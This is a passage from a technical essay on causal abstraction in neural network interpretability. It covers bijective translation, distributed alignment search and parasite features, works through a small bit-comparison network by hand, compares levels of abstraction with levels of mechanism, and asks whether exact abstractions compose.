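An alignment can put each low-level variable in only one group, which is a problem even for simple physics. Beckers and Halpern describe an object by its velocity, height and mass at the low level, and by its kinetic and potential energy at a higher level. Mass contributes to both energies, so it would have to be in two groups.

We can solve this by recoding the object before grouping any variables. If we treat velocity as speed, ignoring direction, we can describe the object by its kinetic energy, potential energy and mass. We can recover the speed and height from these three numbers as long as the mass is not zero, so the recoding discards nothing. Each energy is now a separate variable, and we can drop the mass.

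Geiger and colleagues call a one-to-one recoding of this kind a *bijective translation*. They prove that such a translation is always an exact transformation, but it does not change the level of abstraction.

Neural networks need translation for the same reason the energies do. A single neuron often helps represent several concepts, and a single concept is often spread over many neurons. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that researchers who intervene on neurons in the ordinary way implicitly assume instead that each high-level variable is represented by its own set of neurons.

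Geiger and colleagues show how translation helps with a model that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees:

$$Y_1 = 0.94\,x_1 + 0.34\,x_2, \qquad Y_2 = -0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The decimals are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, rounded. The output's function undoes the tilt, adds the two results and checks whether the total is 2. The two neurons together encode both inputs perfectly, but each neuron's value is a mixture of the two.

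Suppose we run the model on (1, 0) and want to replace the second input's contribution with what it would be on (0, 1). The model should then behave as if both inputs were 1, and output 1. If we copy the value of neuron $Y_2$ from the run on (0, 1), both neurons hold 0.94. Undoing the tilt gives a total of about 1.77, so the model outputs 0.

Now we translate before swapping. Rotating the axes back by 20 degrees turns the hidden states into (1, 0) and (0, 1). We swap the second coordinate, which gives (1, 1), and rotate forward again. The neurons hold 1.28 and 0.60, the total is 2, and the output is 1. We had to change both neurons to change one high-level variable. Geiger and colleagues call this operation a *distributed interchange intervention*.

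This operation changes the functions of both original neurons rather than fixing their values. The new functions depend on the old ones because the coordinate that we did not swap must stay the same. Geiger and colleagues call an operation that turns old functions into new ones an *interventional*. A simple case is setting the tens digit of a number to 0, which turns 347 into 307 and 1,285 into 1,205.

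Interventionals can change a model in almost any way, so the theory allows only sets of them that behave like ordinary interventions. If two interventionals in a set target different variables, the order in which they are applied must not matter, and if they target the same variable, the later one must cancel the earlier. Interventionals that come from a translation always meet these conditions.

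### No computation without abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, combine translation with constructive abstraction. A high-level model H is an *abstraction-under-translation* of a low-level model L if H is a constructive abstraction of some translation of L. This lets us first recode the low-level variables without losing information, then group them and discard detail.

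Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. Early answers required only that the system's states map onto the computation's states in the right sequence, which critics thought far too easy to satisfy. Geiger, Harding and Icard use abstraction-under-translation to give a stricter answer. Under their "No Computation without Abstraction" principle, a system implements a computation only if the computation is an abstraction-under-translation of the system, so the mapping must also get the effects of interventions right.

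The principle states a necessary condition, and the paper gives a case that raises the question of whether it is sufficient. The case uses the earlier algorithm for comparing two pairs of shapes, with four bits in place of the shapes. Like the algorithm, a circuit checks whether the first two bits match, but it computes the final answer from all four bits in a single step, so it has no variable for whether the last two bits match.

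Still, the algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of the circuit. The last two bits match exactly when the circuit's first check agrees with its final answer, so we can recode those two variables, one-to-one, as the algorithm's two checks. This translation makes some interventions awkward. To set the algorithm's first check to "match", we have to fix the circuit's first check and also replace the function for its final answer with one that depends only on the last two bits.

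Geiger, Harding and Icard understand why someone would deny that this circuit implements the algorithm. They are still inclined to accept the condition as sufficient, because the recoding provides a set of controls with predictable effects, as a causal explanation should. But they think it may not provide predictions about new inputs. If a child who can compare shapes and faces uses the three-step algorithm, we would expect the child to be able to compare arrows too. An algorithm that appears only under a contrived recoding gives less reason to expect success on new inputs, and if any recoding is allowed, the condition hardly excludes anything. This is one reason to allow only simple recodings, such as rotations.

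### How distributed alignment search finds a rotation

We knew the angle in the 20-degree example because someone had built it into the model. Geiger and colleagues also set a network's weights by hand to compare two pairs of shapes. Four neurons in its first hidden layer represent whether the first pair matches, and the other four represent whether the second pair does. With three shapes there are only 81 possible inputs, so they could check the algorithm against every interchange intervention. But Geiger, Harding and Icard report that when researchers trained a network on the task, no grouping of its neurons gave an abstraction without the rotation mentioned earlier.

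*Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, is a method for finding such a rotation. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced it as a replacement for brute-force searches through sets of neurons. The researcher begins with a high-level algorithm, a place in the network to look, such as the residual stream after a certain layer, and a number of dimensions, $k$, for the variable of interest. The search then repeats the following steps:

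- Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and record the activation vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$ at the chosen place.
- Rotate both vectors with a matrix $R$, replace $k$ coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back.
- Let the network continue from the new vector and compare its output with the algorithm's output under the corresponding intervention.
- Adjust $R$ slightly so that the network's output moves closer to the algorithm's, leaving the network's own weights alone.

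For one high-level variable, the formula for the swap in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) comes down to

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}(P_0 R h_b + P_1 R h_s)$$

where $P_1$ keeps the $k$ chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and $P_0$ does the opposite. In the 20-degree model, $R$ would turn the axes back by 20 degrees and $P_1$ would keep only the second coordinate. After training, researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which network and algorithm give the same output, preferably on pairs of inputs that the search has not used.

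The search adjusts the rotation, but the researcher still has to choose the other settings, including the layer and the number of dimensions for each variable. *Boundless DAS*, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns the number of dimensions. It lets a coordinate come partly from the base and partly from the source, in proportions that training can adjust, which avoids a separate search for every possible size. Finding the right layer can still require fitting rotations at many places in the network, as *PLOT* (2026) notes. *PLOT* tries to narrow down these places by matching the effects of interventions on the algorithm's variables with those of interventions at candidate places.

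A successful search finds a subspace for each variable, but if the subspace has several dimensions, the axes inside it are arbitrary. Rotating them within the subspace doesn't change the effect of any swap, since a swap replaces the whole subspace. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) studies more generally which recodings are guaranteed to preserve a constructive abstraction once its groups are fixed. A one-dimensional subspace leaves less freedom. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) explains that the value of such a feature is the projection of the activation vector onto a line.

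The original experiments already showed that a variable can align perfectly with a network and still leave out information the network represents. *Finding Alignments* reported perfect alignments for two kinds of variable, whether two things are equal and whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". But the subspace for entailment broke down into parts that represented the identities of the words, so the entailment variable was a summary of that information. The subspace for equality did not break down in this way, so there is better reason to think that the network itself computes and uses that coarse variable.

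A more serious problem is that a search may connect two things that are separate in the network. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are", then add a neuron that records whether the subject of the sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so nothing else in the model can depend on it.

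Suppose the gender neuron is −1 for "The man next to the counter" and +1 for "The woman next to the counter". A separate direction controls the verb, with negative values leading to "is" and positive values to "are", and both sentences have −0.5 along it. A rotation can create a new axis halfway between the gender neuron and the verb direction. If we copy only the coordinate on this axis from the sentence about the woman into the sentence about the man, both values rise by 1. The gender neuron goes to 0 and the verb direction to +0.5, so the model now continues with "are". It looks as if the subject's gender controls the number of the verb, although the model never uses gender.

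Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. Using DAS with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, they found real ones in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful feature. The parasite in the imagined model is easy to expose, because changing the gender neuron alone has no effect on the verb. In a trained model nobody has labelled the two directions in advance, so a researcher must look for a way to separate them before trusting the fit.

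## The two relations compared on one small network

In a language model, researchers are usually unsure which parts matter and which description fits, so it is hard to see where the two relations differ. A network with 13 variables is small enough that we can check every claim about it by hand. The one used here is a simplified version of the network that Geiger and colleagues built to compare two pairs of shapes, with a single bit in place of each shape.

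The network receives four bits, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and has to determine whether the left pair, $a$ and $b$, *agrees* with the right pair, $c$ and $d$. The pairs agree if both contain equal bits, as in 11 and 00, or if both contain unequal bits, as in 10 and 01. Otherwise they *disagree*.

### The weights and one full run

Four neurons in the first hidden layer look for differences within the pairs:

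$$L_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b), \quad L_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a), \quad R_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d), \quad R_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c)$$

$L_1$ is 1 when the left pair is 10, and $L_2$ is 1 when it is 01. If the left bits are equal, both neurons are 0. The sum $L_1 + L_2$ is therefore 1 when the left bits differ and 0 when they don't, and $R_1 + R_2$ does the same for the right bits. Four more neurons, in the second hidden layer, work with these sums:

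$$M_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(L_1 + L_2 - R_1 - R_2), \qquad M_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(R_1 + R_2 - L_1 - L_2)$$

$$M_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(L_1 + L_2), \qquad M_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(R_1 + R_2)$$

The output is

$$Y = M_1 + M_2 - 0.99\,M_3 - 0.99\,M_4$$

We read a positive $Y$ as "disagree" and a zero or negative $Y$ as "agree". Every weight in the network is 1, −1 or 0, apart from the two weights of −0.99 at the end.

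Suppose the input is 11 on the left and 01 on the right. The left bits are equal, so $L_1$ and $L_2$ are both 0. On the right, $R_1$ is 0 and $R_2$ is 1. $M_1$ would be −1, but ReLU turns it into 0. $M_2$ is 1, $M_3$ is 0 and $M_4$ is 1. The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is positive, so the network correctly classifies the input as "disagree".

The second hidden layer depends only on whether each pair contains a difference, so four rows cover all 16 inputs:

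| Left bits | Right bits | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ | $M_4$ | $Y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | agree |
| unequal | equal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | disagree |
| equal | unequal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | disagree |
| unequal | unequal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | agree |

If the minus signs in front of 0.99 were plus signs, $Y$ would be 1.98 when both pairs contain a difference, and the network would wrongly output "disagree".

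Geiger's *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)* uses −0.999999 for the same weights in the larger network. The objects there are pairs of numbers with two decimal places, so two unequal objects can differ by a total of 0.01 to 4. If the left objects differed by 0.01 and the right objects by 4, a weight of −0.99 would give 3.99 − 0.99 × 4.01, or about 0.02, and the network would output "disagree" although the objects are unequal on both sides. With −0.999999 the result is about −0.02, which gives the correct output. In the small network, −0.99 is close enough to −1 because bits are either equal or differ by exactly 1.

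### The algorithm and a matching intervention

The algorithm checks each pair for a match and then compares the two results. The variables for its three gates are $P$ (left), $Q$ (right) and $C$ (the answer). With the four inputs, that makes seven variables.

The alignment assigns each input bit to itself, $L_1$ and $L_2$ to $P$, $R_1$ and $R_2$ to $Q$, and $Y$ to $C$. The neurons $M_1$ to $M_4$ go into the leftover group, which corresponds to no variable in the algorithm. For $P$, the values (0, 0) translate to "equal", and both (1, 0) and (0, 1) translate to "unequal". The map for $Q$ is the same. A positive $Y$ translates to "disagree", and any other $Y$ that an input produces translates to "agree".

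We now intervene on both models. The base input is again 11 on the left and 01 on the right, for which both models return "disagree". The source input is 10 on the left and 00 on the right, which gives (1, 0) for $L_1$ and $L_2$. We insert these values into the network's run on the base input. Both sums are now 1, so $M_1$ and $M_2$ are 0, $M_3$ and $M_4$ are 1, and $Y$ is −1.98. The network's answer changes to "agree".

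In the algorithm, the same intervention sets $P$ to "unequal". $Q$ was already "unequal", so $C$ also changes to "agree". The two models give the same answer, and their other variables match as well.

Interchange interventions of this kind can produce only nine combinations of hidden values, because $L_1$ and $L_2$ have three possible pairs of values on ordinary inputs, and so do $R_1$ and $R_2$. The algorithm matches the network for all nine. The larger network has far more combinations. Geiger ran 2,048 interchange interventions on it, and all gave the answer the algorithm predicted.

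These tests are less demanding than they look. Inserting the left values from 10 into a run on 11 and 01 leaves the rest of the network in the same state as the input 10 and 01 would, because the left neurons receive only left bits and the right neurons only right bits. Anyone who knows this wiring and has checked the network's answers on all 16 inputs can predict the result of every such swap. In a trained network, neurons usually mix the two pairs, so a swap can put the network in a state that no single input produces, and the result would be harder to predict.

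### An intervention that no input produces

No input makes $L_1$ and $L_2$ both positive, since $a - b$ and $b - a$ cannot both be above zero, but we can set both neurons to 1 directly. If we do this when the right bits are equal, $M_1$ and $M_3$ are both 2, and the output is 2 − 0.99 × 2 = 0.02.

The alignment has no translation for (1, 1), and no ordinary input gives an output of 0.02. Geiger and colleagues count the match between the two models as failing when the network ends in a state with no translation. The algorithm is therefore an abstraction of the network only because the alignment leaves this intervention out.

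Translating (1, 1) as "unequal" happens to repair the alignment. When the right bits are equal, the algorithm then returns "disagree", and so does the network, because its output is positive. When they are unequal, $Y$ is 1 − 0.99 × 3 = −1.97, and both models return "agree".

But this repair doesn't work for every setting. Suppose we set $L_1$ to 0.001 and $L_2$ to 0. If the right bits are equal, $Y$ is 0.001 − 0.00099, which is just above zero, so the network outputs "disagree" and we would have to translate (0.001, 0) as "unequal". If the right bits are unequal, $Y$ is 0.999 − 0.99 × 1.001, or about 0.008. The network outputs "disagree" again, but now we would have to translate the same values as "equal", so no single translation fits both results.

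Whether this matters depends on what the algorithm is for. It correctly predicts what the network does on every input and after every interchange intervention on the aligned neurons. But it is not a reliable guide for controlling the network by gradually raising or lowering $L_1$, because the network has intermediate states between "equal" and "unequal" that the algorithm lacks.

### The same network taken apart

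We can also describe this network by its parts. $L_1$ and $L_2$ together make up a left comparer, which registers whether the left bits differ, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ make up a right comparer. The second hidden layer compares the results. To find out which parts are components of the mechanism for the network's answers, we can start by setting them to zero and counting the errors:

| Neurons set to zero | Wrong answers out of 16 |
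|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 4 |
| $L_1$ and $L_2$ | 8 |
| $M_1$ | 4 |
| $M_2$ | 4 |
| $M_3$ and $M_4$ | 0 |
| $M_1$, $M_2$, $M_3$ and $M_4$ | 8 |

Without $L_1$, the network treats 10 on the left as if the bits were equal, so it gives the wrong answer on all four inputs that begin with 10. $L_1$ is also active on exactly those inputs, and switching it on when the left bits are equal reverses the answer. $L_1$ therefore passes the test in both directions, and we can count it as a component of the left comparer and of the whole network.

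The second hidden layer is also a component, although the algorithm has no variable for it. Without this layer, the network outputs "agree" for every input. The layer's computation appears in the algorithm only as the function of $C$, the rule that compares $P$ with $Q$. A causal model treats that rule as a single step, but in the network $M_1$ and $M_2$ carry it out, each handling one way the pairs can disagree.

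Dropping a variable from the description is different from ablating a part of the network. To drop $M_1$, we substitute its formula into the formula for $Y$, which then depends directly on the $L$ and $R$ neurons. Every answer stays correct because the new formula still includes $M_1$'s contribution. Ablating $M_1$ removes that contribution and makes four answers wrong. A variable's absence from a successful algorithm is therefore not evidence that the corresponding part does nothing.

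$M_3$ and $M_4$, on the other hand, are not needed for the answers. With both deleted, the network still answers all 16 inputs correctly, so neither was just making up for the loss of the other. They are there because the larger network needs them. If the left objects differ by 0.5 and the right objects by 0.3, the gap between the two differences is 0.2, and a network that used only the gap would wrongly answer "disagree". Subtracting almost all of the differences' total, 0.8, makes the output negative and the answer correct. With bits, any two nonzero differences are the same size, so no correction is needed.

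Setting $M_3$ to zero never causes an error, but resampling ablation sometimes does, which could give a researcher the impression that $M_3$ matters. Suppose the left bits are equal and the right bits unequal, and we give $M_3$ the value 1 from an input whose left bits differ. The output becomes 1 − 0.99 − 0.99 = −0.98, so the answer wrongly changes from "disagree" to "agree". Such errors show that a misplaced signal from $M_3$ can disturb the network, but not that the network needs $M_3$ to answer correctly.

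### Where the two orderings coincide and where they don't

We can describe the same part at a higher level of abstraction. The left comparer has the ordinary states (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we merge (1, 0) and (0, 1) into "unequal", we still describe the same two neurons but no longer say which bit was 1.

We can also move up a level of mechanism without abstracting. $L_1$ is a component of the left comparer, but a description of $L_1$ is not a more detailed description of the comparer. When $L_1$ is 0, the comparer could be at (0, 0) or (0, 1), so no map can turn the value of $L_1$ into "equal" or "unequal". To describe the comparer, we have to add information about $L_2$, but abstraction only removes information.

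Sometimes one step moves up a level of both abstraction and mechanism. If we merge $L_1$ and $L_2$ into a single variable that holds both of their values, we get a coarser model, in which we can no longer set $L_1$ alone. The new variable also stands for the left comparer, which has $L_1$ as a component. But this depends on which neurons we merge. Merging $L_1$ with $R_1$, and $L_2$ with $R_2$, would give an equally good constructive abstraction, because that model would also match the network whenever we set whole groups. Yet $L_1$ and $R_1$ are not a comparer, because their values together don't determine whether the bits differ on either side.

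Finally, two items can be unrelated in both orderings. $L_1$ passes its output to $M_1$, but neither neuron is a part of the other. We also can't work out $M_1$ from $L_1$ alone, because $M_1$ depends on the other three neurons in the first hidden layer as well. $M_1$ is "higher" only in the sense that it comes later in processing.

| | Levels of mechanism | Levels of abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Items ordered | The activities of parts and wholes | Causal models of the same system |
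| Relation | The lower activity is a component of the higher one | A map turns the lower model into the higher one and preserves the effects of interventions |
| What is lost on the way up | Nothing, since the whole still contains the part | Distinctions, such as which of two unequal bits was 1 |
| Evidence | Changing the part changes what the whole does, and the part is active when the whole does it | Intervening on both models gives matching results |
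| Example | $L_1$, the left comparer, the network | The values of $L_1$ and $L_2$, then "equal" or "unequal" |

### Is abstraction already part of mechanistic explanation?

Several philosophers hold that explaining a system by its mechanism already involves abstraction. The two relations may therefore be less separate than the table and Craver's warnings about the word "level" suggest.

In *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*, Levy and Bechtel (2013) point out that biologists often explain what a system does by its pattern of connections and leave out most of what they know about the parts. Their example is research on network motifs, small wiring patterns that recur in systems such as gene regulation. In one common motif, gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z needs both X and Y. A brief signal from X ends before enough of Y's product has built up, so Z responds only to lasting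 signals. This explanation works for any genes connected this way, provided Y's product takes time to build up.

The small network has an explanation of the same kind. A diagram showing two identical comparers feeding a unit that compares their results is enough to explain why it makes no difference which pair is on the left. Including the number 0.99 would add nothing to that explanation.

Boone and Piccinini (2016) go further in *Mechanistic Abstraction* and argue that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation leaves out detail, because only some of the parts, and only some of what those parts can do, are responsible for the phenomenon. For example, if we triple every weight into the first hidden layer, every later activation triples. $Y$ also triples but keeps its sign, so no answer changes. The mechanism for the answers therefore includes the fact that $L_1$ is active on 10, but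 not that its activation is 1.

The idle neurons provide an even better argument for their side. $M_3$ and $M_4$ are not components of the mechanism for the network's *answers*, but $M_3$ does affect the exact output. When only the left bits differ, $Y$ is 0.01, and without $M_3$ it would be 1. So whether $M_3$ is a component depends on whether we describe the output as a number or merge all positive numbers into "disagree". We had to choose a level of abstraction for the behaviour before we could say which parts belonged to its mechanism.

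Piccinini later developed a more general account of how parts and wholes are related, which he summarises in *Composition, Realization, and Constitutive Explanation*, a post about his book *Neurocognitive Mechanisms* (2020). On this account, a whole is whatever stays the same through certain changes in its parts, as a ship does when someone replaces a few planks. A property of the whole is an *aspect* of the properties of its parts. Between them, the parts of a ship do everything the ship does, along with many things it doesn't, such as holding each other together. Piccinini concludes that psychology is not independent of neuroscience, because understanding a higher level includes knowing which aspect of the lower level it is.

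This fits the left comparer well. "Unequal" is an aspect that (1, 0) and (0, 1) share, and we understand it better once we know that it leaves out which neuron is active. But Piccinini's account also contains two relations. *Composition* relates parts to wholes, while *realization* relates the properties of the parts to the properties of the whole. He combines them in one theory but keeps them distinct.

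In *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) apply the idea to neural networks as models of the brain. They start from Kaplan and Craver's (2011) "model-to-mechanism mapping" (3M) requirement. Under 3M, a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between its variables correspond to causal relations in the mechanism. Critics of neural network models object that artificial neurons are too unlike real ones to correspond to anything in a brain.

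Cao and Yamins reply with a modified requirement, 3M++, which has two steps. We first choose a level of description that leaves out detail but is complete enough to run, so that the model responds to an actual stimulus. We then compare the model with a brain using the same kind of mapping we would need to compare two animals' brains. No two animals have exactly the same neurons, so a model should not have to match a brain more closely than another brain of the same species does.

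We can test this requirement by comparing the small network with a copy in which $L_1$ and $L_2$ have changed places and every activation is three times as large. We can match the copy to the original neuron by neuron just by reordering the neurons and rescaling their activations. We cannot map the algorithm's $P$ to the neurons this way, because "unequal" doesn't specify whether $L_1$ or $L_2$ is active. The algorithm therefore seems not to meet 3M++ as a model of individual neurons, even though it runs and is a constructive abstraction of the network. It could still meet 3M++ as a model of the comparers if we first agreed to describe both networks only by whether each comparer is active.

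Craver can accept all of this. In *Are More Details Better?* (2020), he and Kaplan deny that their view requires a mechanistic explanation to include every detail or that adding detail always improves one. They hold that only relevant details matter. Both sides therefore accept that good mechanistic explanations leave things out, and they disagree only about whether that makes levels of abstraction and levels of mechanism a single ordering.

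The small network suggests that it doesn't. An account of the parts can leave out $M_3$ and $M_4$, because they make no difference to the answers. The algorithm also leaves out $M_1$ and $M_2$, which do make a difference. It can do this because an abstraction only has to preserve the effects of the interventions it covers, and this one covers none on the second hidden layer. Boone and Piccinini are right that we need some abstraction to pick out components at all, but an abstraction can also discard components we have already picked out.

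The distinction is easy to lose in interpretability research. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) defines a circuit explanation of a network as one in which the circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network's computational graph. Its example is a part of GPT-2 small, the attention heads and connections that complete the name in a sentence. The three-gate algorithm also meets the definition if we allow only the interventions that its alignment covers. But someone who took the algorithm's variables for a full list of the network's working parts would miss $M_1$ and $M_2$, without which the network gives the wrong answer on half of its inputs.

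## Whether exact abstractions compose

We can describe the same computer in bits, in assembly code or in a programming language. If the assembly code is an exact transformation of the bits, and the program is an exact transformation of the assembly code, then the program is also an exact transformation of the bits, provided the two transformations are compatible. Levels of mechanism do not always compose in this way, because a part of a component can matter to that component without mattering to the whole mechanism.

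### Two squares side by side

Call the lowest model L, the middle model K and the highest model H. The first link has maps $\tau_1$ and $\omega_1$ from L to K, and the second has maps $\tau_2$ and $\omega_2$ from K to H. For any intervention $I$ on L that both links cover,

$$\tau_2(\tau_1(\mathrm{Solve}(L_I))) = \tau_2(\mathrm{Solve}(K_{\omega_1(I)})) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega_2(\omega_1(I))})$$

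Each equality holds because the corresponding link is exact. If we draw each link as a commuting square, we can place the two squares side by side so that they share the edge on which we run K. Every route from the top left corner to the bottom right corner then ends at the same state of H.

The conditions on $\omega$ also carry over. If every intervention on H comes from one on K, and every intervention on K comes from one on L, then every intervention on H comes from one on L. If $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ each preserve order, so does applying one after the other. This is the whole proof that Rubenstein and colleagues give. They use the result to shorten other proofs. For example, to show that we can drop any number of variables that affect nothing else, they show that we can drop one and then repeat the step.

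Suppose a computer program contains the line y = x + 1. The assembly code copies a number from memory cell A into a register, adds 1 and stores the result in cell B. In hardware, each cell is a row of eight bits. If we set the bits of A to 00000101, the hardware leaves 00000110 in B. The first link translates this state as "A is 5 and B is 6", and the second translates that as "x is 5 and y is 6". If we instead translate the intervention, first to "set A to 5" and then to "set x to 5", the program also gives 6 for y.

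A chain of abstractions can cover fewer interventions than its first link. For example, we could set the register's bits to 9 just before the machine stores the result. This translates into assembly code as "set the register to 9", but not into the program, because the program has no variable for the register.

### When two true links do not join

Geiger and colleagues also state that the composition of exact transformations is exact, but they add the condition "when these compositions are all defined". Rubenstein's version doesn't need this condition because it treats the permitted interventions as part of the causal model. Two models with the same variables and functions but different permitted interventions are therefore different models, and one cannot be substituted for the other in a chain of transformations.

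A barometer example shows what can go wrong. In L, air pressure determines both the needle's position and the weather. In K, pressure moves the needle and the needle causes the weather. H has only the needle and the weather, with the needle causing the weather. The pressure is high unless someone lowers it.

| Intervention | L | K | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the pressure | needle low, storm | needle low, storm | no such variable |
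| Push the needle down | needle low, fair | needle low, storm | needle low, storm |

Suppose the first link covers only interventions on the pressure. L and K then always agree, so K is an exact transformation of L even though K is wrong about what causes storms. Suppose the second link covers only interventions on the needle. K and H then always agree, so this link is also exact. But pushing the needle down brings a storm in H and not in L.

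The two links don't compose because the second needs an intervention on K that the first doesn't cover. The only case both cover is the one with no intervention. We could still force H to count as an exact transformation of L by translating "lower the pressure" directly as "push the needle down", since the needle and the weather would then match. But Beckers and Halpern excluded this sort of pairing by deriving $\omega$ from $\tau$.

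Something similar could easily happen in interpretability. One team might test an algorithm against a network by swapping activations in a single layer. Another team might then simplify the algorithm on paper, relying on what it does when they set a variable that the first team never tested. The combined claim could be false even if both results are correct. The second team also can't assume that the first result extends to more interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues note that their examples would stop being exact if they allowed a larger set of interventions on the low-level model.

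*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) proves a similar result for causal spaces, which describe systems by probabilities rather than equations. Its "causal transformations" include both abstracting a system and placing a small system inside a larger one. Two of them compose if the first is an abstraction, but otherwise they may not. In the paper's counterexample, an intervention on the last system has no equivalent in the first. The same problem could arise when someone moves from part of a network to the whole and then abstracts the whole, because interventions on the abstraction may involve variables outside the original part.

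The highest level in a chain can also be an exact abstraction of the lowest when the middle level is not. If we intervene only on the inputs, "return the maximum" is an exact transformation of both the maximum-finding network and the compare-and-pick algorithm, but the network and the algorithm no longer match once we intervene on the algorithm's middle variable.

### Grouping after grouping

Constructive abstractions avoid the barometer problem. The alignment determines their $\omega$, which must cover every intervention that sets whole groups of variables. K would have failed at the first link, because a constructive abstraction of L with a variable for the needle must also correctly predict what happens when we push the needle.

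To join two constructive abstractions, we combine their groups and then their value maps. Suppose the group for a variable $X$ in H consists of the variables $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$ in K. The combined group and map are

$$\Pi_X = \Pi_{Y_1} \cup \dots \cup \Pi_{Y_n}, \qquad \pi_X = \pi'_X(\pi_{Y_1}, \dots, \pi_{Y_n})$$

where $\pi'_X$ is the second link's map for $X$. The combined groups cannot overlap, because the groups in each link don't. Any low-level variables that either link drops go into the leftover group. An intervention that sets the whole of $\Pi_X$ also sets every group inside it, so the first link covers it and passes the second link an intervention that it covers too.

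In the example of the 99 voters, the first link replaces their votes with a total for each group of 33, and a second link can replace those three totals with one overall total. If we set the votes so that the groups contain 20, 15 and 10 votes in favour, the overall total is 45 and the petition fails. Adding up all 99 votes at once gives the same total. The combined abstraction covers setting all 99 votes but, unlike the first link, doesn't cover setting the votes of one group alone.

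### Recoding after merging

Abstraction-under-translation lets us recode a model one-to-one before grouping its variables. Two one-to-one recodings in a row make another one-to-one recoding, so recodings compose. But a chain of two abstractions-under-translation consists of a recoding, a grouping, a second recoding and a second grouping. For the chain to count as a single abstraction-under-translation, we have to move the second recoding ahead of the first grouping.

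Two links compose if each rotates activation space and then drops coordinates. Suppose the first link rotates a vector of 768 activations and keeps ten coordinates, and the second rotates those ten and keeps two. We can do both rotations first, applying the second only to the ten coordinates and leaving the other 758 unchanged, and then keep the same two. The two rotations combine into one, so the result is also a rotation followed by a choice of coordinates.

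It can fail if a link merges values. Let L have a variable $X_1$ with values 0, 1 and 2, and a variable $X_2$ with values 0 and 1. The first link merges two values of $X_1$: both 0 and 1 become $A = 0$, while 2 becomes $A = 1$. The second link recodes $A$ and $X_2$ as

$$U = A \oplus X_2, \qquad V = X_2$$

where $\oplus$ is XOR, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. This recoding discards nothing, since we can recover $A$ as $U \oplus V$.

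The second link again needs interventions that the first doesn't yet cover. To change $V$ while leaving $U$ alone, we have to change $A$ and $X_2$ together, and the new value of $A$ depends on the old one. We can extend the first link by choosing one value of $X_1$ to stand for each value of $A$, such as 0 for $A = 0$ and 2 for $A = 1$. The joined maps then give an exact transformation. To see whether they also have the form of an abstraction-under-translation, we can count the states of L behind each state of H:

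| | $V = 0$ | $V = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $U = 0$ | 2 | 1 |
| $U = 1$ | 1 | 2 |

For example, the 2 in the top left stands for the low-level states (0, 0) and (1, 0), which both give $A = 0$ and $X_2 = 0$.

Now suppose that one recoding of L, followed by a separate map for each variable, could produce the same table. After the recoding, one group of variables would determine $U$, another would determine $V$, and some variables might be left over. Let $p_u$ be the number of settings of the first group that translate to $U = u$, let $q_v$ be the number of settings of the second that translate to $V = v$, and let $r$ be the number of settings of the leftover variables. The groups don't overlap, so every setting of one can occur with every setting of another. The number of states behind $(u, v)$ is therefore

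$$n_{uv} = p_u\, q_v\, r$$

A table of this form has rank one, so its rows are multiples of each other. In a two-by-two table, this makes the products of the two diagonals equal. Here the products are 2 × 2 = 4 and 1 × 1 = 1, so no single recoding followed by separate maps can produce the joined map.

The trouble comes from merging values unevenly. If $X_1$ had four values and we merged them in pairs, every entry in the table would be 2. We could then recode $X_1$ as two bits, with the first bit equal to $A$, and replace that bit with $A \oplus X_2$.

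This derivation applies to finite models and to maps that translate every state. It rules out only the joined map, so another map might still make H an abstraction-under-translation of L. Such a map exists in the simplest case, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are inputs with no effect on each other. We can call the merged $X_1$ "$U$" and $X_2$ "$V$".

A different example rules out every map. L has two input bits, $i$ and $j$, and a variable $X = 2i + j$. $X$ can take the integer values 0 to 4, but it reaches 4 only if we intervene. The first link merges 3 and 4. The second recodes the remaining four values as two bits, $U$ and $V$, which copy $i$ and $j$ on ordinary inputs.

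L has 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 states, and H has four variables: $i$, $j$, $U$ and $V$. If H were an abstraction-under-translation of L, some recoding of L would have a separate group of variables for each of the four, with at least two settings per group. The numbers of settings of these groups and of any leftover variables would have to multiply to 20. But 20 has only three prime factors, so it cannot be the product of four or more whole numbers greater than 1. Leaving some states untranslated doesn't help, because the recoding must still include them. Abstraction-under-translation therefore does not compose in general.

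This may not matter much for real networks. If we delete the value 4, which no input produces, a single recoding is enough. Counting states also doesn't help when activations are real numbers, because infinitely many low-level states can then correspond to each high-level state. Still, a researcher who recodes an algorithm that already merges values should check the result directly against the network, rather than assume that a simple recoding of the network exists.

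### What category theory adds

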